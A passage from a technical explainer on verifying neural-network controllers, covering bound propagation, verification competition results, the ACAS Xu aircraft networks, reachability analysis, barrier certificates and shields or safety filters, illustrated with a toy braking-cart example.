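A single bound can prove a region safe even if the region contains an enormous number of combinations of ReLUs being on or off. Splitting the input range works well when there are few inputs, but for an image with 3,072 input values, halving each range just once would produce 2^3072 parts. For networks with that many inputs, verifiers usually split on whether a particular ReLU is on or off, and they only need to do this for ReLUs whose state is uncertain.

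The tool α,β-CROWN combines these ideas. It optimizes the slopes of its linear bounds, uses β-CROWN to include the on-off splits in the bound calculation, and processes many parts at once on a graphics processor. For some smaller networks, it also uses mixed-integer solving.

### Finding all the unsafe inputs

A verifier can stop once it finds one violation, but an engineer may want to know how common violations are. If the small network had to keep y at 0.2 or more, a verifier might return x = 0.1 as a counterexample, although every x below 0.2 violates the requirement, which is 20% of the region. A network that failed on a millionth of the region would get the same "unsafe" verdict.

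In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) argue that this verdict contains too little information for choosing between models, improving training or building a shield. They show that counting the violating inputs is #P-complete, like counting all the solutions of a logical formula. They offer an exact method and a randomized one that needs much less computation and gives a provable probabilistic bound on the count.

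Other methods map the unsafe inputs. In a comparison reported in the survey by Marzari and colleagues, an exact method took 6,352 seconds to map the unsafe region of VCAS, an aircraft collision-avoidance task. PREMAP, which uses linear bounds, covered 90.8% of the region in 12.8 seconds with no error. RF-ProVe, a probabilistic method, covered 90.5% in 0.3 seconds with an error of 0.06%. An incomplete map can show developers where to collect more training data, but a shield that relied on it would miss the unsafe inputs in the gaps.

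### Accepting a small chance of error

Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli propose PT-LiRPA, which gives up certainty to get tighter bounds. It runs the network on random inputs from X and records the lowest and highest value at each neuron. The sample is unlikely to include the true extremes, so these ranges are usually too narrow. The method widens them by a margin estimated from the most extreme values in the sample, then computes linear bounds as usual, using the widened ranges in place of guaranteed ones. In their example network, this raises the lower bound from CROWN's −42 to −34.9, close to the true −33.0.

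If each end of each range has a probability p of being wrong, all the ranges in a network of m neurons are correct with probability at least 1 − 2mp. For a network with 300 neurons, 99% confidence requires p to be below about 0.000017.

In tests on seven image classifiers, with ten images for each, PT-LiRPA certified at 99% confidence image disturbances 1.6 to 3.6 times as large as those CROWN certified. Its advantage over newer linear methods was smaller, but the disturbances it certified were still at least 1.5 times as large on the network tested.

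Marzari and colleagues present the method as a complement to proof for problems where proof fails. Its margins depend on an assumption about how the extreme values are distributed, and both the sample and the margin could miss a dangerous output that occurs only in a tiny part of X. Unlike testing the whole system on random runs, the method uses samples only to tighten a calculation about a single decision.

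### The aircraft networks

Much of this research developed around ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers first computed a large table of advisories from a Markov decision process. To save memory, they proposed replacing the table with neural networks about a thousand times smaller. Bak and Tran (2022) describe the early prototype that researchers have since analysed in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*.

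The prototype has 45 networks with 300 neurons each. The previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation determine which network runs. Each network takes five inputs, which are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It outputs a score for each of five advisories, which are "clear of conflict" and weak and strong turns to the left and right. The prototype chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

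One of its standard properties requires a turn whenever the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. X contains all such situations within set limits, and Y contains the outputs in which "clear of conflict" has the lowest score. *Reluplex* tested its solver on these networks and reported that it could handle networks ten times as large as earlier methods could, but some of the original checks took days and others never finished.

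These checks are now routine. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem. α,β-CROWN often needed about two seconds. The tools proved 139 of the properties and, for each of the other 47, found an input for which the network gives a forbidden answer.

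### What verifiers can solve in 2026

The competition's main track had 3,373 problems in 24 benchmarks. α,β-CROWN came first, solving 3,164 (93.8%). Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 92.1%. PyRAT solved 79.4% and NeuralSAT 78.2%. Marabou did not take part.

These totals make the problems look somewhat easier than they are. Almost a third of the problems come from a single benchmark of small text classifiers, and the top two tools solved all of those. Without that benchmark, the share of problems α,β-CROWN solved falls to 90.9%. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, solved 46% of the full set.

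Results for individual benchmarks are more informative:

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Problems | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 100% | 100% |
| VGGNet16 (images) | 138 million | 18 | 100% | 88.9% |
| TinyImageNet (images) | 3.6 million | 200 | 88.5% | 89.0% |
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 80.0% | 79.0% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 61.5% | 55.5% |

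Size alone doesn't determine how hard a network is to verify. Every problem for the largest network, VGGNet16, was solved, while α,β-CROWN failed on more than a third of the problems for transformers about two thousand times smaller. Some of the VGGNet16 problems change only one pixel, so X is small. Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU, and the benchmark's designers had also removed the easy cases. Controllers like those in ACAS Xu are among the easier networks to verify because they have few inputs and simple layers, but a policy that acts on camera images is not.

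The results are hard to compare with those of earlier years because the benchmarks change. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest with 16 main benchmarks, and the next year's contest had 24.

### Errors in the verifiers

A proof can be wrong if the program that produces it has a bug. Ladner and colleagues count 94 answers from NeuralSAT that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, 58 from nnenum, one from α,β-CROWN, and none from Vibecheck or PyRAT. A new tool, Agate, had 955, after a late bug invalidated its counterexamples. The competition deducts 150 points for an incorrect result and awards 10 for a correct one.

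The count probably misses some errors. The organizers can check a reported violation by running the network on the reported input, but they can usually refute a claim that a property holds only when another tool finds a counterexample. ACT, for example, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. The benchmark's designers had removed most problems with known counterexamples, and they warn that it may therefore fail to reveal unsound verifiers.

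Two benchmarks test whether verifiers give correct answers. SAT ReLU converts logic problems with known answers into networks, much as in the 3-SAT construction above. SoundnessBench hides counterexamples where standard searches are unlikely to find them. It exposed the one error found in α,β-CROWN and eight of the errors found in NeuralSAT.

Rounding can also make a verifier's result wrong. Many verifiers treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but a computer running the network rounds at every step. An output very close to the edge of Y can therefore be safe in the proof but forbidden in practice, or the reverse. PyRAT accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. The 2026 organizers standardized the software that checks counterexamples, which makes borderline results reproducible but not necessarily correct.

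Proof checking offers a better defence than comparing tools. The verifier would have to output a proof that a separate, much simpler program can check. For the small network, the proof could consist of the split at x = 0.5 and the lower bound of 0 on each side. The checker would confirm that the two parts cover X and recompute both bounds, and it wouldn't need a record of how the verifier chose the split. A bug in the search could then waste time, but a false proof would be accepted only if the checker was faulty too. Researchers have built methods for generating such proofs, and Ladner and colleagues describe requiring them as a longer-term goal for the competition.

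### Safe decisions in an unsafe run

Proving that every individual decision is correct may not be enough to keep the aircraft apart. Bak and Tran point out that the usual ACAS Xu properties cover a single use of the network, not how the aircraft moves or what the network will advise a second later. They analysed the whole control loop, assuming perfect sensors, immediate obedience to every advisory, ideal manoeuvres and another aircraft that only flies straight. Even under these favourable assumptions, they found cases in which the original networks let the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other at the same altitude, which counts as a near mid-air collision.

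The same can happen with the cart, which cannot avoid the wall once it reaches d = 3 at speed 3. Suppose a verifier proves that the policy never chooses an action that hits the wall in the current step if another action would avoid it. A policy that holds its speed at d = 6 and v = 3 passes this check, although the cart then reaches d = 3 at speed 3 and is certain to crash.

A stricter property requiring the cart to brake whenever its speed is 3 and d is 6 or less would catch the mistake. A verifier can check this property one decision at a time, but finding the threshold of 6 requires following the cart through its later steps.

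## Can safety be proved for a whole run?

The rule that the cart must brake at speed 3 whenever d is 6 or less came from following individual runs by hand. A proof of safety must cover every run from every permitted starting state. A computer can construct such a proof by following a set of states forward in time, or by finding a boundary that no run can cross.

### Following all the runs together

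Closed-loop reachability analysis repeats a short cycle:

1. Start with a set that contains every possible initial state.
2. Use bound propagation to find every action the network might choose in that set.
3. Apply those actions through the model of the dynamics, which gives a set containing every possible next state.
4. Check whether this new set touches an unsafe state. If not, return to step 2 with the new set.

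Now the cart's distance d can be any number, not just a whole one. At speed 3, the policy holds the cart's speed when d is at least 7 and brakes otherwise. At lower speeds, it always brakes. If the cart starts at speed 3 with d between 8 and 9, every run holds once, which brings d to between 5 and 6, and then brakes until the cart stops. The distance is between 3 and 4 at speed 2, and between 2 and 3 at speed 1 and at rest, so no run hits the wall. A stopped cart that keeps braking never moves again, so this proof covers runs of any length. Usually, a proof covers only as many steps as the computer has followed.

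A start between 9 and 11 is harder to verify. After one step, d is between 6 and 8, so some runs now hold while others brake. A simple tool records only that the action is "hold or brake" and applies both actions to the whole range. It therefore includes a cart that holds at d = 6 and reaches d = 3 at speed 3, where a crash is certain. The policy never does this, but the tool still raises an alarm.

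Splitting the range at 7 removes the false alarm. Carts between 6 and 7 brake and stop with d between 3 and 4. Carts between 7 and 8 hold once more, then brake and stop with d between 1 and 2, so both parts are safe.

### How the sets grow

Small errors in the sets compound because each set is the starting point for the next. For example, suppose a robot starts up to 1 metre to either side of the centre of its lane, and its controller halves that distance at every step. After ten steps, the robot is actually at most about 1 millimetre off centre. A tool that uses interval bounds records the position as −1 to 1 and the correction as −0.5 to 0.5, but loses the relationship between them. Adding the ranges gives −1.5 to 1.5 after one step, and after ten steps the computed range extends about 58 metres to either side.

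Linear bounds keep that relationship, so the computed range halves at each step, as the real error does. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) presents a tool that works this way. At each control step, the tool computes linear bounds on the network's action, then moves the set through the equations of motion in smaller time steps, preserving the linear relationships.

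The computed sets still grew. For a simulated quadrotor drone, Shen and Chou divided the volume of the computed set by the volume that sampled runs covered. The table gives the median ratio for runs up to five times the original length.

| Length of run | 1× | 2× | 3× | 4× | 5× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without splitting | 1.9 | 2.2 | 3.8 | 3.9 | 18.6 |
| Split into eight parts | 1.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 6.2 |

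These medians exclude runs whose computed set became infinite, so they understate the problem. Splitting reduced the share of such runs from 42% to 24%, so its medians include difficult runs that the first row omits. This may be why splitting sometimes appears to make the ratio worse.

Splitting adds little running time on a graphics processor. In another test, using eight parts cut the volume from 91.9 to 27.6, while the running time rose from about 2 to 5 milliseconds. Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify. When Shen and Chou added the size of the reachable sets to the training penalty, the sets became much tighter and performance fell only slightly.

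More dimensions do not always make the calculation much slower. It took 0.14 seconds for one quadrotor, whose state has 12 dimensions, and 0.20 seconds for six coupled quadrotors, whose state has 72. The computed position ranges for the six were on average 1.37 times as wide as the sampled ones, but the calculation covered only two seconds of flight. A ten-joint arm with 40 dimensions was harder. Along one axis, the computed range for the arm's tip was almost twice as wide as the sampled range, and still 1.4 times as wide after splitting into 512 parts.

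A verifier can be more precise if it treats the whole run as one calculation. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) links a copy of the controller and the dynamics for every time step into a single graph, so bounds on a late step can still refer to the starting state. Its algorithm, CLIPPER, then uses branch and bound, splitting either the range of a state at some time step or a neuron in one of the copies. Joint calculations can be slow. In a ten-step test by Shen and Chou, bounding all the steps jointly gave slightly tighter sets than their own step-by-step method but took about 100 times as long.

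*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) combines forward analysis with backward analysis, which starts from a chosen set of states and computes which earlier states lead to them. For the cart, a backward search would start at the wall, find d = 3 at speed 3, and then d = 6 at speed 3 if the policy holds there. If an exhaustive backward search never reaches a starting state, the policy is safe.

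### A boundary no run can cross

With reachability analysis, a longer run needs more calculation. A barrier certificate avoids this by reducing the proof to a single step. It is a function h of the state that meets three conditions:

- h ≥ 0 in every starting state;
- h < 0 in every unsafe state;
- if h ≥ 0 now, then h ≥ 0 after the next step.

Every run starts with h ≥ 0 and no step can make h negative, so no run can reach an unsafe state, however long it lasts.

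On the dry floor, a certificate for the cart is

h = d − v(v − 1)/2 − 1

The term v(v − 1)/2 is the distance the cart covers if it brakes at once. From speed 3, for example, it moves two cells, then one, then none. So h is the number of spare cells that would be left after the cart stopped.

A crashed cart has d ≤ 0, so h is at most −1 and the second condition holds. The first condition limits where the cart may start. It excludes only four of the cart's 40 states, which are d = 1, 2 and 3 at speed 3, and d = 1 at speed 2. A crash is unavoidable from all four.

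The third condition depends on the policy. Braking from any positive speed v shortens both the distance to the wall and the stopping distance by v − 1 cells, so h stays the same. A cart with h ≥ 0 can therefore always stop in time. Holding lowers h by v. Accelerating lowers it by 2v + 1, except at speed 3, the maximum, where it has the same effect as holding. The table shows the smallest distance at which each action keeps h from becoming negative.

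| Speed | Brake | Hold | Accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 7 |

A policy is safe for runs of any length if it never chooses an action when the distance is below the minimum for that action. A verifier can check this one decision at a time. For example, a policy that holds at d = 6 and speed 3 fails this check because h drops from 2 to −1.

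Since braking never lowers h, every state with h ≥ 0 has at least one safe action. A function with this property is called a control barrier function. It guarantees that a safe action exists, but the policy may not choose one, so engineers must either check the policy as above or use the function to correct the policy's actions at run time.

Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, state a standard theorem that a system is safe if and only if a certificate exists. To see why a safe system must have one, let h be 1 in every state that some run can reach and −1 everywhere else. This function meets all three conditions, but writing it down requires working out every reachable state, which certificates are meant to avoid. The hard part is therefore finding a certificate simple enough to check.

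Alavi and colleagues make the search easier for monotone systems, whose dynamics preserve the order of states. The cart is monotone under a fixed sequence of actions because starting nearer the wall or faster never leaves it farther away or slower. Checking the worst corner of a region therefore covers the rest. They used this approach to certify a network of oscillators with 13,659 state variables and a traffic network with 1,000, while competing methods failed to converge or ran out of memory.

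But a policy can destroy this order. Suppose the policy holds its speed at d = 7 and brakes at d = 6. A cart that starts at d = 7 with speed 3 is at d = 4 with speed 3 one step later. A cart that starts one cell nearer at the same speed is also at d = 4, but with speed 2, so the cart with the worse start is now better off. Alavi and colleagues point out that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, which extends the method to systems that are not naturally monotone.

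### Stability and chance

A barrier certificate does not prove that the controller ever completes its task, because a cart that stays parked at d = 10 forever also satisfies the certificate's conditions.

A Lyapunov function proves stability, meaning that the system settles at a target. It is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, and it falls until the system gets there. If the cart always brakes, its speed v is a Lyapunov function, because it falls by 1 at each step until the cart stops. But v also falls if the cart brakes from d = 3 at speed 3 and hits the wall, so it does not prove safety.

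Some tasks require a system to reach a goal and stay safe on the way, which is called a reach-avoid property. For example, a delivery drone must reach its destination without hitting obstacles. If the drone's dynamics are random, a certificate can only show that it will succeed with at least a certain probability.

On the slippery floor, a failed attempt to brake lowers h by v, so h no longer meets the third condition. A certificate for random dynamics instead uses a function W that is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and does not rise on average from one step to the next. The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most the starting value of W.

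The late braker, which crashes in 27.1% of runs, starts braking at d = 4 and speed 3, where W = 0.271. With probability 0.9 the brakes work and it reaches d = 2 at speed 2, where W = 0.19. With probability 0.1 they fail and it reaches d = 1 at speed 3, where a crash is certain and W = 1. The average value of W after this step is 0.9 × 0.19 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.271, the same as before it, so W has not risen on average. The bound is exact here because W is the true crash probability in each state. In larger systems, the true probability is usually unknown, and a W that meets the conditions may give a much looser bound.

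*Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of extending such certificates to reach-avoid properties. One adds a second function whose average value falls by at least a fixed amount per step until the system reaches its target. This pair is often too strict because its safety bound covers every departure from the safe region, even after the task is finished. Gaussian noise has no upper limit, so it will eventually push a system out of any bounded region, which makes the bound useless. Newer conditions count only departures before the system reaches the target.

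Cao and colleagues tested the conditions on four systems with two state variables each. On the first, the strict pair failed at every setting. With one of the newer conditions, they took 2.5 seconds to prove a success probability of at least 0.15 using a polynomial of degree 8, and 18 seconds to prove at least 0.65 using one of degree 16. All of these conditions are sound but not complete, so failing to find a certificate does not show that the real probability is lower.

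### Learning a certificate

The solver that found those polynomials works only when the system's equations are polynomials too. For other systems, researchers often train a neural network as the certificate:

1. Train the network on sample states, with a penalty wherever it violates a condition.
2. Use a verifier to search the whole region for a remaining violation.
3. If the verifier finds one, add it to the samples and train again. If it proves that none exists, the certificate is valid.

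The training can be unreliable as long as the final check is sound. *LLM2Cert* (2026) applies this principle by having language models propose certificates that a solver or the proof assistant Lean then checks.

However, the loop may never end, and new counterexamples do not always improve the network. Cao and colleagues found no neural certificate for the first two systems within ten rounds, although polynomials worked for both. On the third system, under one condition, a network with two layers of four neurons ran for 153 seconds without proving a success probability of 0.8, while one with two layers of eight proved it in 31 seconds. The fourth system contains a sine function, which rules out the polynomial solver, but neural certificates with the newer conditions proved a success probability of at least 0.6 in 47 to 183 seconds.

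Trained certificates can also be wrong. In *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025) checked 24 of them on four systems with two to six dimensions and proved seven false. A false certificate cannot prove that a system is safe, but the system may still be safe. Checking time rose steeply with network size. For the six-dimensional system, checking a network with two layers of twelve neurons took about 90 times as long as checking one with two layers of eight.

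*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) replaces exact solving with linear bounds and splitting. The method bounds both the certificate's output and its slope, because in continuous time the third condition concerns how fast the certificate changes as the system moves. Verifying one certificate took 1.7 seconds, compared with 635 seconds for the solver dReal, which timed out on two harder cases. The method's hardest case took 36 minutes and about 3 million regions, although its network had the same layer sizes as the one verified in 1.7 seconds. The controlled system can therefore affect verification time as much as the certificate's size does.

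Newer methods combine training and checking. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) computes the training penalty over whole sets of states instead of samples, so a penalty of zero proves the certificate valid without a separate check. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) trains the controller and its certificate together for systems with random disturbances. It succeeded on all four systems tested, with a required probability of 0.95 for reaching the goal while avoiding unsafe states. One system was a pendulum that had to swing upright with limited torque while avoiding high speeds and full rotations.

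As Marzari and colleagues point out, engineers who use learned certificates no longer have to follow long runs, but they have another neural network to verify.

### Rules about the order of events

A barrier certificate can prove "always d ≥ 1", but "d > 2 until v = 0" also depends on the past. A cart at d = 2 with speed 1 breaks the second rule unless it has already stopped once, which can't be determined from its current d and v.

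Verifiers add the missing memory with an automaton, a small machine that reads the run one state at a time. For this rule, it needs three memory states: "waiting", "satisfied" and "violated". It starts in "waiting", moves to "satisfied" if v = 0, and moves to "violated" if d ≤ 2 while the cart is still moving. Once it leaves "waiting", it never changes memory state again.

The verifier then combines the cart and the automaton into a single system, their product, whose states record d, v and the memory. The cart's 40 states become at most 120. The rule about order is now an ordinary safety property, that no run reaches "violated", so reachability analysis and barrier certificates apply. "Until" also requires the cart to stop eventually, but this follows automatically, because a cart that never stops must come within two cells of the wall.

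Some rules require the system to keep making progress. For the office robot that must keep returning to two offices, Manganaris and colleagues show an automaton with three memory states. The automaton cycles through these states as the robot visits one office and then the other, and the robot complies if the automaton returns to its starting state infinitely often. A proof of this must show that the robot always reaches the next office, as well as that it avoids bad states. One way to show this is to find a function whose value decreases until the robot arrives.

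The memory can become very large. If a robot must visit ten rooms in any order, the automaton has to record which rooms the robot has visited, and there are 2^10 = 1,024 possibilities. Each additional room doubles that number. Marzari and colleagues warn that the product can be exponentially larger than the original system, which makes formal verification intractable for systems with many dimensions or long runs.

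### The model and the machine

Like the proof for the dry floor, all these proofs cover only the model. Researchers usually account for the difference between the model and the machine by adding a bounded disturbance to the model. In the definition Akinwande and colleagues use, an unknown term within fixed limits affects the state at every step, and the proof must hold for every possible sequence of these terms.

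For example, the cart might roll up to one extra cell in any step in which it moves. Braking from speed 3 involves two such steps, so the cart needs two more cells to stop, and it is safe at speed 3 only if d is at least 6 instead of 4. Holding at speed 3 can now use up four cells, so the policy may hold only when d is at least 10 instead of 7. A similar margin deals with the sensor that reads one cell too high. On the dry floor with no extra rolling, a policy is safe if it holds at speed 3 only when the reading is at least 8.

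This reply is good when engineers can measure the disturbance. They then need to show only that the cart never rolls more than one extra cell, not that the model is exactly right. If the cart ever rolls two extra cells, the proof no longer applies. A wider limit covers larger disturbances but also makes the reachable sets larger. If the limit is too wide, the proof fails or the policy has to be so cautious that the cart is of little use.

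On the slippery floor, a worst-case proof is impossible because any number of braking attempts could fail in a row. The cart that brakes at once from d = 7 has a crash probability of 3.7%, but this figure assumes the failures are independent. If instead one floor in ten were so wet that braking never worked, and the others were dry, the first attempt to brake would still fail 10% of the time, but the crash probability would rise to 10%.

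The gap between a model and the real machine is harder to bound when the model is a neural network. Shen and Chou note that their planner's guarantees hold for the learned dynamics, and suggest adding calibrated bounds on the model's error. Such bounds come from data, so they hold only with some probability and under conditions like those in the data. Shen and Chou also ran the planner on a real robot arm, but describe that evaluation as qualitative.

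*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) extends closed-loop verification to controllers that act on camera images. This adds another source of error, because the proof also depends on how well the world model represents what the real camera would see.

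## How does a shield stop unsafe actions?

Instead of retraining a policy that fails verification, an engineer can put a shield between the policy and the machine to block or replace unsafe actions. The proof then has to cover only the shield and the world model, so the size and opacity of the policy's network no longer matter.

### Finding the safe states

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, adapted an earlier idea from formal verification to learned policies. To build their kind of shield for the cart, a computer first finds every state from which the cart can avoid the wall for ever. It starts with all 40 states and works in rounds. In each round, it removes any state from which every action leads to a crash or to a state it has already removed:

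1. The first round removes d = 1 and d = 2 at speed 3, and d = 1 at speed 2. From these states, the cart hits the wall on the next step even if it brakes.
2. The second round removes d = 3 at speed 3. Braking there leads to d = 1 at speed 2, which is already gone, and the other actions crash at once.
3. The third round finds nothing to remove, so the computer stops.

The four removed states are the ones that the cart's barrier certificate excluded. The remaining 36 are the safe set, and the shield allows only actions that lead to another state in it. An action that gives the cart a new speed w uses up w cells at once, plus the stopping distance from that speed, so the shield allows it only if d is greater than w(w + 1)/2. At d = 5 and v = 2, this gives:

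| Action | New speed w | d must be greater than | Allowed at d = 5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Hold | 2 | 3 | Yes |
| Accelerate | 3 | 6 | No |

Accelerating would take the cart to d = 2 at speed 3, which the constraint allows. But even if the cart then braked, it would move two more cells to d = 0 and crash.

As with a barrier certificate, checking one action at a time protects the whole run because every allowed action keeps the cart in the safe set. The shield always has an action to allow because the computer has removed every state without one from the safe set.

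The shield is also maximally permissive, meaning it blocks an action only if a violation could become unavoidable afterwards. The cart's shield blocks 18 of the 108 combinations of a safe state and an action. A shield that also banned speed 3 would be just as safe, but the cart would take longer to arrive.

When the environment is uncertain, Alshiekh and colleagues compute the safe set by solving a game in which the environment always makes the most harmful move the model permits. One of their examples is a hot-water tank that must neither run dry nor reach 100 litres. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, 0 to 1 litre per second flows out, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. Their shield blocks opening the valve above 93 litres, because at 94 litres, three seconds of full inflow with no outflow would fill the tank to its limit.

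This shield's model has only 602 states and leaves out how the heater's energy use depends on the water level. The policy learns that relationship by trial and error, while the shield prevents unsafe actions.

### Offering a list or replacing a choice

A shield can act before or after the policy chooses. A pre-shield gives the policy a list of allowed actions, which at d = 5 and v = 2 contains "brake" and "hold". A post-shield lets the policy choose any action and replaces the choice if it is unsafe. Both keep the cart in the safe set.

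Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, offer both types of shield in a software library and describe the trade-off. A pre-shield needs a learning algorithm that can handle a changing list of actions. A post-shield works with any algorithm, but it may bias learning because the agent does not always execute the action its policy chose.

The designer of a post-shield must also choose what replaces an unsafe action. The replacement could be a fixed action such as braking, the safest action available, or the allowed action that the policy rates highest. Alshiekh and colleagues have the policy rank actions, and the shield picks the first safe one. In one of their grid worlds, only a version with three ranked actions and no penalty for unsafe proposals found the best path.

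### Filters for continuous actions

Many robots choose actions from a continuous range, such as how much force a motor applies, so a shield can't list every allowed action. A shield for such actions is usually called a safety filter. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) compares two rules for when and how a filter should intervene.

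A switching filter predicts the state that the proposed action would lead to. If that state is in the safe set, the filter allows the action. Otherwise it switches to a backup controller, usually a simple one that is safe but poor at the task. Some switching filters use a safe set computed in advance. Others simulate the backup controller from the predicted state and check that it keeps the system safe, which avoids computing the set but requires more computation at every step.

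The other kind of filter makes the smallest change that satisfies a barrier condition. At every step, it solves the problem

minimise ‖u − u_policy‖²

subject to a_c(x) · u ≥ b_c(x) for every constraint c

Here u_policy is the proposed action, u is the action the robot will execute, and x is the state. Each inequality comes from a barrier function h, like the one used to prove the cart safe. In the simplest case, the inequality requires h to fall no faster than α times its current value, so the robot must approach the boundary more and more slowly. Because the problem has a squared distance and linear constraints, it is a quadratic program, and computers solve small ones in well under a millisecond.

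For example, suppose a robot is driving towards a wall and must keep its distance d from the wall at least 1 metre. It sets its speed u directly, once per second. Then h = d − 1, and with α = 0.5 the condition becomes u ≤ 0.5(d − 1). The robot starts 5 metres away, and its policy always proposes 3 metres per second. The switching filter's backup controller stops the robot.

| Second | Switching filter: speed, new distance | Smallest change: speed, new distance |
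|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 2 m | 2, 3 m |
| 2 | 0, 2 m | 1, 2 m |
| 3 | 0, 2 m | 0.5, 1.5 m |
| 4 | 0, 2 m | 0.25, 1.25 m |

The switching filter intervenes later, and does so abruptly. The other filter intervenes from the start but lets the robot keep moving closer. A larger α would make this second filter intervene later.

The quadratic program may have no solution. For example, a drone that controls only its acceleration may be moving towards an obstacle so fast that no permitted acceleration satisfies the condition. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) handles such cases by letting the program violate a constraint at a heavy penalty. The program then always returns an action, but that action may violate the constraint. The paper's filter also must keep every pair of robots apart, so the number of constraints grows with the square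 of the team's size. Solving the program took 0.3 milliseconds for three robots and 16.9 milliseconds for twenty, which is a third of the time available in each control step.

### Learning the safe set

Exact methods for computing the largest safe set don't scale beyond about six continuous state variables, according to Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*. For more complex robots, researchers often train a network to estimate a safety value instead:

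V(s) = min{ℓ(s), max over actions of V(next state)}

Here ℓ(s) is the current margin, which is d − 1 for the cart. V(s) is therefore the smallest margin over the rest of the run if every action from s onward is the safest one, and a state is safe if V is at least 0. For the cart, V is 3 when d = 5 and v = 2, and −2 when d = 2 and v = 3. Reinforcement learning can estimate V and the safest action from simulated runs, much as it estimates future reward.

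This also works for failures that nobody can write as a formula. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) wanted a robot arm to lift an open bag of sweets without spilling them. They trained a world model to predict how camera images change with the robot's actions, and a classifier to detect failures from the model's internal representation. They then learned V from runs simulated by the world model. The filter reduced safety failures by 63.6% compared with an imitation-trained policy alone.

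But a learned V is not guaranteed to be correct. Suppose it gives the cart's state at d = 3 and speed 3 a value slightly above 0, when the true value is −1. The filter will let the cart enter that state, and no later action can keep it safe. One such error invalidates the argument that checking each step protects the whole run. The opposite error, rating a safe state as unsafe, usually only reduces performance. Nakamura and colleagues note that, even with a perfect solution for V, the assurance would hold only relative to the data used to train the world model and the classifier.

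Simulating an action before allowing it can restore some of the safety lost by relying on a learned V. Oh and colleagues tested two filters on a simulated car, both using a learned backup controller. The first relied on the learned V and allowed some violations. The second simulated the proposed action followed by the backup controller, and allowed the action only if the car came safely to a stop in that simulation. It had no violations in five training runs on each of two tasks. A poor backup controller makes the second filter overcautious but not unsafe, provided the simulator is accurate and the car starts in a safe state.

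Even an exact simulator isn't always enough. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026), a study of filters for robot policies that follow language instructions, reports that a filter with an exact simulator raised the safety rate in all eight combinations of policy and benchmark, by 11.5 to 30.8 percentage points. In one combination, however, the rate was still only 63.4%, up from 40.4%.

The most extensive test on a physical robot comes from Chuang, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters*. Their robot hand had to turn and shift objects such as a knife and a wineglass into requested positions without dropping them. Their filter adds a learned correction to every action. In training, it earned reward for each step without a drop, and less reward the larger its correction. In simulation, they compared it with learned versions of the two rules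 above, using a rubber duck:

| Filter | Goals reached | Goals with a drop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1% | 9.1% |
| Learned correction | 91.3% | 4.5% |
| Smallest change | 82.0% | 4.8% |
| Switching | 79.3% | 8.2% |

Chuang and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because an object often slips after a barely visible change in finger motion, so it is hard to predict which action will cause a drop. The other two filters must predict the drop before they intervene, while the learned correction adjusts every action a little.

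On the real hand, with motion capture tracking the object, the filter cut drops from 16 to 4 in 1,200 goals, but it also lowered the share of goals reached from 95.2% to 91.5%. With only a wrist camera, drops fell from 88 to 46. The filter was less useful on tasks unlike those it was trained on. When the hand had to pick up the duck and set it upright, it succeeded in 7 of 10 trials without the filter and 3 of 10 with it.

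### What shielding does to reward

A shield can lower reward by blocking unsafe actions that would earn more. The delivery robot earned 6.4 under its cost limit by crossing the forbidden zone in one run out of ten. With a shield that blocks entry to the zone, it earns 6, the most any policy can earn without violations.

Oh and colleagues prove that if an ordinary learning algorithm finds the best policy in an environment with a perfect filter, it has also found the best safe policy. A perfect filter intervenes only when an action would leave the largest safe set. It leaves every safe policy unchanged, so it never rules out the best one. The executed actions are safe whatever policy runs behind the filter, so no policy can get more reward than the best safe policy.

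The theorem does not cover filters that block too much. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) warns that frequent or large interventions can pull a robot far from its intended behaviour, because the filter prioritises the constraint over the task.

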